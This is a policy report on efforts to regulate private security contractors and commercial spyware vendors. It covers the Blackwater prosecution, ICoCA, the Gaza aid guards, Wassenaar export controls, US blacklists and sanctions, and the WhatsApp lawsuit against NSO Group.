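On 16 September 2007 a Blackwater convoy working for the State Department drove into Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad roundabout, after a car bomb exploded near an American official. The guards opened fire on the traffic with machine guns and grenade launchers. They said they had thought a white car was another bomb and that they had come under attack. Iraqi investigators found that nobody had fired at the guards and counted 17 dead civilians. The FBI concluded that at least 14 of the killings were unjustified.

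Iraq's government announced that it was expelling Blackwater, but the company was escorting diplomats again within days because the State Department had nobody else to do it. Ryan Crocker, the US ambassador, had told senators that month that the department could never employ enough agents of its own to protect its staff in Iraq.

Murder is a crime in the United States, but it was unclear whether any American court could hear this case. The difficulty arose in steps:

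1. Order 17 closed the Iraqi courts, and Washington did not waive the immunity.
2. The ordinary federal law against murder applies in the United States and a few special places, such as American embassies and bases. Nisour Square was an Iraqi street.
3. Congress had extended military justice in 2006 to civilians accompanying troops in operations like Iraq. But these guards accompanied diplomats, and the Supreme Court had long been hostile to trying civilians by court-martial.
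4. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets civilian courts try serious crimes by people who work for the armed forces abroad. At first it covered only the Defense Department's own contractors.
5. After the torture at Abu Ghraib prison, Congress added other agencies' contractors in 2004, but only where their work relates to "supporting the mission of the Department of Defense overseas".

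The case therefore depended on whether guarding diplomats supported the military's mission. The defence said diplomacy was the State Department's business. Prosecutors answered that the military's mission included rebuilding Iraq, and that private guards freed soldiers who would otherwise have escorted the diplomats. A federal appeals court accepted the prosecutors' view in August 2017, almost ten years after the shooting.

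The prosecution also nearly collapsed because it used statements that State Department investigators had made the guards give under threat of dismissal. A judge threw out the charges for that reason in December 2009, but an appeals court revived the case in 2011. In October 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three colleagues of manslaughter and other crimes. The 2017 ruling ordered a new trial for Slatten and shorter terms for the others. In 2019 Slatten was sentenced to life, and the other three to between 12 and 15 years.

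President Donald Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. The case had shown that an American court could convict a State Department contractor, but it had taken so long that few prosecutors would choose to repeat it. Congress repeatedly failed to pass bills that would have covered every federal contractor abroad, whatever the agency's mission.

### Montreux and the code of conduct

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun talks on contractors before Nisour Square, and in September 2008 the talks led 17 governments, including the United States, China, Iraq and South Africa, to agree to the Montreux Document. It sets out the legal duties that already bind states that hire contractors, states where contractors work and states where the companies are based, but it is not itself a treaty. It also recommends more than 70 good practices, such as vetting staff and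 giving victims a way to complain. About 60 states now support it. UN talks on a binding instrument continue, with a fifth formal meeting in April 2025, according to the Swiss report.

In November 2010, 58 companies signed a separate text, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. It forbids firing at people except to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a grave crime that threatens life. Signing had no consequences, and about 700 companies had signed by 2013. That year governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to check on them. Members must file annual self-assessments, accept monitoring and obtain certification within three years, according to an ICoCA factsheet (2020).

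Far fewer companies accepted those terms. The annual report from ICoCA (2025) lists 177 companies, 85 of them certified, and eight member governments. In 2025 the association took up nine complaints against security companies and expelled no members. Those figures could mean that members behave well, or that few victims in Somalia or Iraq have heard of the Geneva-based association.

ICoCA's inspections are also limited. After UN experts alleged abuses at a gold mine in Tanzania, ICoCA made its first field-based review there in December 2024. It found no credible evidence against the certified security company, but its remit did not cover the police who also guard the site.

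The association is also short of money. In 2024 it spent just over 2 million Swiss francs, about 265,000 more than it took in, and its reserve fell by half. Company dues supplied nearly 40 per cent of its income, so expelling members would reduce its budget.

The code gained force mainly because customers required companies to join its association, ICoCA. The US State Department made membership a condition for companies bidding to guard its diplomats worldwide. UN guidelines on hiring armed guards also require membership. Swiss embassies in dangerous places may hire only members, and the Swiss report says this rule has persuaded a number of companies to join. Companies can legally stay outside the association, but they lose access to some of the industry's best customers. States copied parts of this approach when they drew up the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools.

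### The American guards in Gaza

In 2025 two American companies worked for a client that those purchasing rules did not cover. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which Israel and the United States backed as a replacement for UN food distribution, opened four fortified sites in May, compared with the roughly 400 the UN had used. Safe Reach Solutions ran logistics and hired UG Solutions of North Carolina to provide armed guards.

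UG Solutions was founded only in 2023. Picard's *In Gaza, Trump Embraces Private Military Contractors* reported that it had a post office box for an address and a nearly empty website. Jovana Ranito, who chaired the UN's working group on mercenaries, told Picard that a lack of relevant experience was normally a red flag.

Neither company appears to have belonged to ICoCA. (The "SRS" on ICoCA's website, in *Promoting Responsible Private Security*, is Scandinavian Risk Solutions of Sweden.) They did not need to join, because their client, a private foundation, did not ask for membership. In written answers in NDTV's *American Mercenaries In Gaza*, UG Solutions said it had vetted every guard and had written rules on the use of force with its clients. Each guard carried a rifle and a pistol, and could use lethal force only when his life was in danger. The company declined to publish the rules.

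According to UN figures cited by the Harvard clinic, 2,613 people were killed and more than 19,000 injured while seeking aid in Gaza during the foundation's five months of operations, most of them near its sites. Observers attribute most of the killings there to Israeli soldiers, but former guards accused colleagues of firing at civilians, and the Associated Press authenticated video of contractors shooting near crowds. On 16 July, at least 24 civilians died in a stampede at one site, according to Airwars' *U.S. Security Contractors*. UG Solutions denied wrongdoing and said it had no control over the Israeli army.

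Campaigners tried most of the available legal routes. In May, TRIAL International, a Geneva organisation that pursues war crimes cases, asked Switzerland to apply its declaration law to the foundation, which had a Swiss branch. According to BIICL's *Privatised Food Delivery in Gaza and Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, the foreign ministry had still not given a public view when TRIAL International followed up, and the branch was later dissolved on administrative grounds. In June, 15 legal and human rights groups warned the companies that they risked prosecution for complicity in war crimes (International Commission of Jurists, *Human Rights, Legal Organizations Warn Privatized “Humanitarian” Operators in Gaza*, 2025). Four members of Congress demanded the rules of engagement in a letter published by Rep. Castro's office (2025).

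Southey (2025), in *U.S. Bullets, U.S. Law*, argues that American law had improved greatly since Nisour Square. Since 2023 the War Crimes Act has covered offenders of any nationality found in the United States. The State Department can cancel a company's arms export privileges, and its licences for guards' weapons normally permit only defensive use. The government could also have required its approval of armed subcontractors as a condition of the $30 million it gave the foundation, but instead it waived the usual audit. Southey is less sure that the law used against Blackwater would apply to the guards, because the Defense Department had no formal mission in Gaza for them to support.

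By August 2025 none of this had produced a case, and Southey blamed the agencies' priorities rather than any gap in the statutes. The argument is convincing on that point, because officials who had labelled the grant a high priority would have had to punish the people carrying it out. The foundation stopped work after the October ceasefire and closed the following month.

### Measuring waste and harm

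The best-known figure on contractors comes from the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress created in 2008. Its final report, published in August 2011, estimated that the United States had lost between $31 billion and $60 billion to waste and fraud in Iraq and Afghanistan. The commissioners reached this range by judging that waste had taken 10 to 20 per cent, and fraud another 5 to 9 per cent, of $206 billion in contracts and grants. The total is an informed judgement, because they drew on hearings, audits and site visits but did not sample contracts at random. It covers everything from canteens to power stations, so it is of little use for judging armed guards in particular.

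The Congressional Budget Office found that hiring a security company in Iraq cost about as much as using an army unit for similar work. But the government can stop paying the company when the war ends, while it keeps the army unit.

Evidence on shootings comes largely from the companies' own reports. A committee of the House of Representatives counted 195 shooting incidents involving Blackwater between January 2005 and September 2007, and Blackwater fired first in more than 80 per cent of them. It had more incidents than the State Department's other two security companies in Iraq combined. Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, replied that his guards had fired on only 56 of 1,873 missions in 2007 and that no diplomat in their care had died. The comparison between companies is suggestive, but Blackwater worked in Baghdad, where the danger was greatest. Guards who drove on after shooting also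 often did not know whom they had hit.

Researchers have also studied how private military companies affect whole wars. In a 2013 article on African civil wars between 1990 and 2008, Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski found that wars ended sooner when several companies worked for the government at once. They suggested that competition pushes each company to deliver. In a 2017 study of weak states between 1990 and 2007, Ulrich Petersohn found that fighting tended to be deadlier when companies strengthened their client's forces. The two results are compatible, since a war can be both shorter and bloodier.

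Neither study can rule out that the wars differed to begin with. A rich government can afford several companies and may also be better placed to win, while a desperate one may hire when the fighting is already at its worst. Few wars involved such companies, so a handful of cases can also sway the result.

### Can buyers control the market?

Singer's *Corporate Warriors* (2003) was pessimistic about governments' ability to control the military companies they hire. A government cannot easily see what a company does in the field, and the company knows more about the cost and the danger. A company paid by the month has little reason to finish early. It can also abandon a contract, whereas a soldier who deserts commits a crime. Singer wanted governments to license, audit and prosecute contractors because he did not expect competition alone to solve these problems.

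In *The Market for Force* (2005), Deborah Avant, another political scientist, distinguished between kinds of control over force. A state that hires a company might gain military capability but lose some political control over who decides to use it. In Croatia, for example, the White House could help one side without sending troops or asking Congress for money. Avant separated capability and political control from social control, which is whether force respects law and accepted norms.

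Avant thought a state could gain influence over military contractors by hiring them. A large customer can insist on training, vetting and human rights rules, and companies will adopt them to win its business. South Africa tried to suppress the trade without buying from it, and its veterans went to work for foreign companies that Pretoria could not influence. The spread of ICoCA membership through embassy contracts fits this argument well.

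In October 2007, after Blackwater guards shot civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad, the State Department began sending its own agents with the company's convoys and ordered cameras for the vehicles. As the buyer, it could have monitored the guards this way all along.

Industry representatives went further than Avant and said that reputation would discipline companies without much regulation. Blackwater's later history does little to support that view. The State Department renewed the company's Iraq contract in 2008. Blackwater lost its work there after Iraq refused it an operating licence in 2009, but in 2010, under its new name, it won a State Department contract worth up to $120 million to guard consulates in Afghanistan.

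Elke Krahmann, who studies the privatisation of security, has replied to optimists about customers' power over military contractors that customers often lack the information, alternatives or will to use it. A lack of will may matter most, since some clients want what a responsible buyer would forbid. Russia, for example, valued the Wagner Group partly because the government could deny responsibility for what the group did.

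A large buyer that does not ask about past conduct can also keep a company in business after others turn away from it. In August 2025, UG Solutions hired a lobbying firm with ties to Trump (The Intercept, 2025). In February 2026 it was in talks about new work in Gaza with the Board of Peace, which Trump set up to oversee the territory's reconstruction. The company said the board had received its proposal "positively" (The New Arab, *US firm in Gaza aid programme, criticised by UN, in talks*, 2026).

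## 2011–2021: export controls on spyware

Some police forces and intelligence agencies buy spyware to misuse it, so pressure from customers does little to restrain the vendors. From 2011, governments turned instead to export licensing by the countries where the vendors were based.

On 5 March 2011, less than a month after President Hosni Mubarak resigned, protesters took over the headquarters of Egypt's state security service in Cairo. The files there included an offer from Gamma International, a British company, to sell FinFisher, a kit for secretly taking over computers, to the service. The price was just over €287,000, according to Threatpost's *UK Firm Offered Custom Malware to Egyptian Security Services*. Gamma denied that the sale had gone through. According to the BBC's *UK firm denies 'cyber-spy' deal with Egypt*, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, said the government would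 want to stop exports that served internal repression, but admitted that the law on software exports was a grey area.

The evidence from Bahrain was stronger. In July 2012 *From Bahrain With Love*, by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, identified FinFisher in malicious files sent to Bahraini dissidents. Gamma said it had not sold the product to Bahrain and suggested that somebody had stolen a demonstration copy.

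Leaked documents undercut that account two years later. The Intercept (2014) reported that the company had helped Bahrain infect 77 computers between 2010 and 2012, including those of human rights lawyers and an opposition leader who was later jailed. In November 2011 the customer told the support desk that all 30 of its "target licenses" were in use. In December it asked for urgent help because it was losing data. The vendor was therefore troubleshooting the system during the crackdown and knew at least how many people its client could watch at once.

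By April 2013, Citizen Lab (2013) had found FinFisher servers in 36 countries. The servers' locations are weaker evidence of who the customers were, because an agency can rent a server abroad. The researchers had also found a similar product, Remote Control System from the Italian company Hacking Team, on the computer of Ahmed Mansoor, the Emirati dissident who received the suspicious text message in 2016.

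### The 2013 wording

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, was the obvious place to act. It began in 1996 as the successor to the committee through which Western states had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. It had 41 members in 2013 and has had 42 since India joined in 2017. Russia is a member, but Israel, China and Cyprus are not.

The members meet each December and can change the control lists only by consensus, so one government can block a change. The lists have legal force only through each member's own law. Each member decides its own licence applications and punishes its own exporters. The others can object to a harmful sale but cannot overrule the government that approved it.

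The new control on spyware started as a British proposal, according to the Export Law Blog. Just Security explains that the drafters had products such as FinFisher in mind. They took two steps to separate these products from exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

They first defined "intrusion software" as software that its makers built or altered specifically to hide from monitoring tools or get past a device's protections. It must also either take or change data on the device, or alter a program's normal execution so that it runs outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers and a few other programming tools.

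Then they listed what needs a licence, and intrusion software itself is not on the list. The controls cover three things around it:

- equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software;
- software for the same purposes;
- "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

FinFisher's intrusion software is the program hidden on a dissident's laptop, but the controlled item is the console the police use to build that program, send it out and read the results. Because the hidden program was not controlled, security researchers could send each other samples of malicious code, and victims did not risk breaking the law by carrying an infected phone across a border. Many readers overlooked this distinction, and Access Now, a digital rights group, partly blamed the gap between the definition of intrusion software and the list of controlled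 items.

The third entry was harder to defend. Researchers who repair security flaws share know-how about breaking in all the time.

### The 2015 backlash

The European Union adopted the new entries in October 2014 (Export Law Blog, 2015). The same month, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition of intrusion software described techniques rather than purposes. Microsoft's Detours library, which programmers use to patch and monitor software, works by changing the path that a program follows. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in the same way.

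Bratus and colleagues wanted export controls to cover software that secretly sends a person's data elsewhere, since surveillance requires that step. Their proposal fitted the drafters' aim better than the definition of intrusion software did, although it would have missed tools that destroy data without copying it. The Wassenaar members did not adopt it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, proposed an American version on 20 May 2015 in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The proposal expressly covered unpublished research into security flaws and how to exploit them, as well as products for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own network. Officials would have looked favourably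 on sales to most American subsidiaries abroad and to a few close allies. They would have refused by default anything that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

Suppose an engineer at a browser company in California discovers that a malicious web page can crash the browser.

1. The engineer writes a short program to test whether an attacker could use the flaw to take control. The program defeats the browser's protections and makes it run outside instructions, so it is intrusion software. It needs no licence.
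2. The engineer writes notes on how the test program works for a colleague in Munich who will repair the flaw. The notes are technology for developing intrusion software, so sending them requires a licence.
3. An Indian colleague in the California office asks for an explanation. Giving one is a deemed export, which is a release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, and it requires another licence.
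4. The team builds a tool that produces hundreds of variants of the test program, to check that the repair holds. The tool generates intrusion software, so sharing it with Munich requires a licence, and officials would presume refusal because it supports a zero-day exploit.

The bureau estimated that each application would take 58 minutes to fill in. The wait for an answer would have mattered more, because the browser's users remain exposed until somebody fixes the flaw.

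Google itself made this complaint. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at the company, expected it to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, for emails, bug reports and even some conversations. The bureau had published guidance that information about a flaw and its causes would not need a licence. Google replied that it sometimes would, and Bratus (2015) told the bureau that the rule was still too broad and ambiguous despite the guidance. This is a real difficulty, because a full explanation of why a flaw is dangerous often amounts to instructions for exploiting it.

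In November 2015, Japan's export rules led HP to withdraw from a hacking contest there, at which it would have bought newly found flaws and passed them immediately to the manufacturers. An HP manager told Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to obtain licences as quickly as the contest required. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, complained that the Wassenaar rules stopped "the good guys" and did nothing to the bad ones. But Ruiu and HP both found Canada's version of the same controls much clearer, so part of the problem was how individual countries had drafted their rules.

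### The rewording and the American rule

Almost 300 comments reached the Commerce Department. Instead of amending its proposal, the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 and asked them to change the text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three changes, which it dates to December 2017:

- The controls now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than "operation" or "communication". Wassenaar Arrangement slides on changes up to 2016 already contain this phrase, so the members had apparently settled it earlier.
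- Know-how that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to a cyberattack no longer needs a licence.
- Products that only deliver basic software updates are exempt.

The second change would have exempted the Californian engineer's notes from the controls. Even so, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) found that applying multilateral export controls to hacking tools still posed many difficult problems.

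Mohawk Global (2022) reported that the American rule appeared in October 2021 and took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule adds the new items to the control list but lifts the licence requirement for most sales through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Whether the exception applies depends on the country, the customer and the intended use.

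| Export from the United States | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Notes on a flaw, to the software's maker in Germany | No |
| Penetration-testing tool, to a bank in France that will test its own network | No |
| The same tool, to an ordinary private company in China | Yes, unless it is for reporting flaws or responding to a cyberattack |
| The same tool, to a government ministry in Israel | Yes, with narrow exceptions for handling cyberattacks |
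| Spyware, to the police in France | Yes |

An exporter cannot use the licence exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break into a device without the permission of its owner or operator. Unlike penetration testers, police who infect a suspect's phone do not have that permission, so an exporter needs a licence to sell them spyware, even if the buyer is a French police force. Officials can still grant the licence after reviewing the sale.

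This test of permission separated defence from surveillance better than the 2013 definition had. *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities* (Shires, 2024) recommends the same test as a general principle, because governments will never agree on which spying is legitimate. The new rule also reduced the licensing burden. The bureau counted 980 shipments in 2020 in the existing product categories that the rule affected, and only 120 of them would have needed a licence under the new terms.

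### Italy, Israel and the European Union

Governments outside the United States made the most important licensing decisions, because American companies were not the main sellers of spyware. Hacking Team had a general licence from the Italian government that let it export to many countries without asking permission for each sale. In July 2015 an intruder published 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, invoices and code. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) reports that its products were then in use in 41 countries.

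Italy withdrew the general licence in the spring of 2016, about nine months after the leak, and Hacking Team then had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. A licensing authority could presumably have asked for the customer list at any time, though. The company survived and became Memento Labs after a sale in 2019, but Feldstein and Kot say it has won few new clients since. The leak probably did more damage than the licensing decision, because it made the company's secret tools public.

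Israel's Defence Ministry licenses spyware exports case by case under a 2007 defence export law. It has used this power partly to serve Israel's foreign policy. Feldstein and Kot recount reports from March 2022 that Israel had blocked the sale of NSO Group's Pegasus to Ukraine and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets. Israeli officials reportedly did not want to provoke Russia, whose forces in Syria tolerated Israeli strikes on Iranian and Hezbollah targets there.

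Approvals also served diplomacy. In January 2022 Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel in United Nations votes after gaining access to Pegasus, and that sales to Arab governments had helped prepare the 2020 agreements normalising relations with Israel. Votes change for many reasons, so the timing does not prove a bargain. The refusals in the Ukrainian and Estonian cases are clearer evidence, because they have few explanations other than diplomacy.

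These cases show that a licensing authority can cut off one customer, or even one use, without stopping the others. The officials were protecting Israel's relations with Russia, whereas the Wassenaar drafters had wanted to protect dissidents. Israel gave less attention to human rights and did not ask EU governments for the assessments it normally required of buyers.

The EU revised its export law in 2021, adding a catch-all clause for surveillance products that are not on any control list. If the authorities tell an exporter that such a product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must report it. The clause removes the need to define every dangerous product in advance, but it depends on national officials being willing to require licences.

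EU member states approved surveillance exports at least 317 times between 2015 and 2017 and refused 14, according to a count by journalists cited by Feldstein and Kot. Official practice then seems to have tightened. In 2019 member states granted 44 licences for listed surveillance items and issued 81 refusals, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same products. Enforcement still varied greatly by country. A committee of the European Parliament concluded that Greece had facilitated the export of Predator, a rival to Pegasus, which ended up with a Sudanese militia accused of war crimes.

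### Mapping the vendors

Officials who want to restrict spyware vendors first have to identify them. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, published in 2024, is the most thorough public attempt to do so. The researchers began with the vendors that Amnesty International, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and the press had already exposed. They then searched company registers and business databases for subsidiaries, owners, suppliers and investors, and required at least two public sources for each entry. They counted a company as a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers had reported that it sold spyware, or if leaks or court records showed that it did.

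The first edition of the dataset covered 1992 to 2023 and contained 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 were vendors. The rest were 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 32 holding companies, 95 investors and 179 individuals. Israel, Italy and India stood out. The eight Israeli vendors and the companies and people connected to them made up almost 44 per cent of the entities.

Company names were an unreliable way to track spyware vendors. About one vendor in seven had changed its name, as had a third of the holding companies. The Israeli vendor Candiru changed its name four times and is now Saito Tech. The parent of Appin Security Group, an Indian company accused of hacking for hire, became an order management business on paper, then Chemieast Engineering, then Sunkissed Organic Farms. A licensing officer who checks applicants against a list of known names would miss a renamed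 company like this. People are easier to follow, since founders in the dataset had been involved in 2.2 companies on average. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that licensing authorities ask for the employment history of key staff.

Spyware vendors also raised money from abroad. The *Mythical Beasts* update (Graham, Roberts and Bansal 2025) found that the number of American investors had risen from 11 to 31 in a year, more than in any other country. One new investor, AE Industrial Partners, invested in Paragon, an Israeli vendor whose spyware the Italian government has used to monitor human rights defenders.

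The dataset is a sample because it can include only companies that left a public trace. Israeli vendors were the most widely reported when the project began, which inflated their share of the early versions. The company registers of Israel and India contain little, while the Czech register records former names, executives and investors, so a Czech company is easier to map than an equally complicated Israeli one. Leaks and government disclosures also distort the picture. The first edition listed only two resellers, both found through files stolen from Hacking Team. The second listed ten in Mexico alone, partly because later Mexican governments had released contracts.

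Feldstein and Kot's inventory for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, lists 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-extraction tools from private companies between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. The buyers were 44 autocracies and 30 democracies. The world has about as many autocracies as democracies, so autocracies were more likely to buy, though many democracies did too. The count is higher than it would be for spyware alone because it includes phone-extraction tools, which police can use only when they have the phone. The inventory also relies heavily on press reports, which overrepresent the vendors that journalists have investigated.

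### QuaDream in Cyprus

The spyware vendor QuaDream is an example of jurisdiction hopping. Two former NSO Group employees and a former military official founded it in Israel in 2016, and it sold a phone-hacking product called Reign. QuaDream later told a Cypriot court that InReach, a company set up in Cyprus in 2017, existed for the "sole purpose" of promoting QuaDream's products within the EU.

Cyprus was attractive for two reasons. Most dual-use goods, including spyware, can move between EU countries without a licence, so a Cypriot company can sell freely to a police force in another member state. The Cypriot government also decides whether to allow the company's sales outside the EU. Software sent from Israel to Cyprus still needs Israeli permission, but Israeli officials regard shipments to EU members as low-risk and have less control over what the Cypriot company does next.

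The court record describes a marketing arm and does not prove that any particular sale avoided Israeli licensing. But Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's investigation of Pegasus, observed that whenever Israel tightened its licensing, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, particularly to Cyprus. Feldstein and Kot describe a case with better evidence of evasion. Israel did not allow exports of phone-interception equipment to Bangladesh, so the Israeli businessman Tal Dilian sold it to the country's monitoring agency through a Cypriot company.

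Much of what the public knows about InReach comes from a dispute with its partner, QuaDream. The two companies fell out in 2020 and went to court in Limassol. In April 2023 Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed QuaDream's spyware, and the company reportedly began to shut down, though it was still registered in Israel in 2024. No export authority had announced any action against QuaDream.

### What the licences achieved

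Those who think export controls failed argue that buyers easily found new suppliers. FinFisher and Hacking Team dominated the market when the Wassenaar members adopted the controls. As those two declined, governments moved to NSO Group, Candiru and Cytrox, the maker of Predator. Feldstein and Kot conclude that removing one vendor leaves demand intact, and that closing all the big ones would help smaller hackers for hire. Many of the governments that were supposed to enforce the controls were also customers. At least 14 EU member states had acquired NSO's Pegasus.

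But the controls also gave prosecutors a way to act against vendors, because selling without a required licence is a crime. German authorities raided FinFisher in 2020, and the company was insolvent by early 2022. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. They probably could not have brought that charge before Europe adopted the 2013 entries.

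The moves to Cyprus suggest that Israeli licences had some effect too, since a company would not open a second headquarters to avoid a rule that did not restrict it. In November 2021, soon after the United States put NSO Group on its Entity List, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. Feldstein and Kot accept that controls can be useful without ending the trade, since fewer people will be hacked if Egypt or the United Arab Emirates is left with cruder tools.

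Licensing gave governments leverage over vendors, but they rarely used it for the purpose the drafters intended. Poor drafting delayed US controls by years, but it does not explain why Italy waited for a leak before acting, or why Greece allowed Predator to be exported. Governments also shared little of the information that licensing produced. Israel's export agency may know what leaves Israel, but it does not publish its records. Nobody combines them with records from Cyprus or Bulgaria, where NSO Group also had subsidiaries, so each authority sees only part of a company that operates in several countries.

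The Atlantic Council's main remedy is to make vendors that bid for government contracts disclose their suppliers and investors, and to have the states that signed a 2023 joint statement on spyware apply the same rule. That would not reach companies that don't want Western customers. The Atlantic Council deplores the rise of American investment, but an article in Lawfare argues that it could be useful, because a government can put pressure on a vendor through owners who live under its laws. This is plausible for a company like Paragon, which has an American subsidiary and has tried hard to enter the American market. Such pressure depends, as the licences did, on a government that is willing to refuse a supplier it might want to use.

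## 2021–2026: blacklists, purchasing bans and lawsuits against spyware vendors

Export licences gave the United States little control over spyware, because most vendors were foreign. But those vendors wanted American servers, software, investors and customers, and in November 2021 the US government began to cut off their access.

It did so partly to protect its own staff. By March 2023, American officials knew or suspected that foreign users of commercial spyware had targeted at least 50 US government employees in at least ten countries.

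### The Entity List

In November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO Group and Candiru to the Entity List, finding that foreign governments had used their products against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy staff. Commerce did not have to prove this in court. A committee of departments needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy. Officials would refuse licences for exports to the two companies unless an applicant gave a strong reason to grant one, a policy that Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) calls a "presumption of denial".

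The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company but barely limits what they may buy from it. Treasury sanctions, which the government later used against another vendor, are much broader.

| Transaction | Vendor on the Entity List | Vendor under Treasury sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| An American company sells it servers | Licence needed, usually refused | Forbidden |
| An American bank handles its money | Usually allowed | Forbidden, and the bank must freeze the money |
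| An American fund buys its shares | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A city police force buys its spyware | Allowed | Forbidden |

Even the narrower measure hurt NSO. Within weeks the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In July 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris gave up talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected, and the next month NSO replaced its chief executive and cut about 100 of its 700 jobs. NSO's managers later testified that it lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. Heavy debts from a 2019 buyout also contributed to these troubles, as did Israel's decision, in the same month as the blacklisting, to cut the number of countries NSO could sell to.

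Candiru's case is less encouraging. The security company Recorded Future has since tracked Candiru's spyware in several countries. In 2025 the Israeli press reported that an American investment firm was buying Candiru's business for about $30 million and moving it into a new company that was not on the blacklist.

The clearest change of conduct came from Sandvine, a Canadian company that sells network equipment rather than spyware. Commerce listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products to censor the web and target activists. Sandvine replaced its leadership and began to pull out of dozens of undemocratic countries, and Commerce removed it from the list that October. Sandvine had a large legitimate business to save, which gave it more reason to reform than a vendor that sells only phone hacking to governments.

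### Purchasing rules, visa bans and sanctions

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14093 in March 2023. The order applies to federal agencies that want to use commercial spyware in their operations, and they may not do so in either of two cases:

- The product poses a significant security or counterintelligence risk to the US government, for example because someone has used it against American officials.
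- There is a significant risk that a foreign government or person will use it improperly, for example against journalists or dissidents.

Under the second condition, a vendor's behaviour abroad can affect its eligibility for US federal contracts, so a company that wants those contracts has a reason to refuse customers who would disqualify it. Deborah Avant described this kind of buyer's power over military contractors, and the United States is a rich enough customer to have some over spyware vendors.

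The order restricts only spyware that an agency judges too risky, and each agency makes that judgment itself, using intelligence reports that the public does not see. Agencies may still buy spyware for testing and research, as the FBI had done with Pegasus in 2019. An agency's head can waive the rule for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. The order does not bind state or city police.

In February 2024 the State Department announced it would refuse visas to people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives. It applied the policy to 13 people that April. Visa records are confidential under American law, so the department did not name the 13, and outsiders cannot tell whether the bans changed anyone's behaviour.

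In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tal Dilian, whose group of companies, Intellexa, sells the Predator spyware, as well as on his colleague Sara Hamou and five of the companies. These were the Treasury's first sanctions against people for trading in spyware. In September it added five more people and another company.

Predator's operators took down much of the infrastructure that researchers had exposed, but Recorded Future later found that Predator's servers had returned after the sanctions and that it had gained a new client (*From Pegasus to Pall Mall*). In December 2025 Google's security researchers attributed to Intellexa 15 of the roughly 70 previously unknown flaws that they had caught attackers using since 2021, and said the company was still in business. The sanctions probably made trading more expensive, since banks avoid sanctioned customers, but they did not stop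 governments that wanted Predator from buying it.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, but not on Dilian. An American official told Reuters that the three had shown they were separating themselves from Intellexa. Sanctions are supposed to work this way, because people have little reason to leave a company if they will stay sanctioned anyway. The Treasury published no evidence of the separation, so outsiders could not check it.

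### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In April and May 2019 NSO's customers attacked about 1,400 people through WhatsApp's calling feature. The attack had three steps:

1. NSO built an altered version of the WhatsApp app that could send WhatsApp's servers messages that the real app could not.
2. A customer entered a phone number, and NSO's system placed a call to that phone through WhatsApp's servers.
3. Hidden code in the data that set up the call made the phone fetch and install Pegasus. The owner did not have to answer.

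WhatsApp fixed the flaw in May. In October it sued NSO in a federal court in California, accusing the company of breaking federal and state anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

NSO argued for more than three years that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for, until the Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in January 2023. Judge Phyllis Hamilton later penalised NSO for failing to hand over Pegasus's source code in a form that WhatsApp's American lawyers could use. In December 2024 she ruled that NSO had broken hacking laws and its contract with WhatsApp, which left a jury to decide only the damages.

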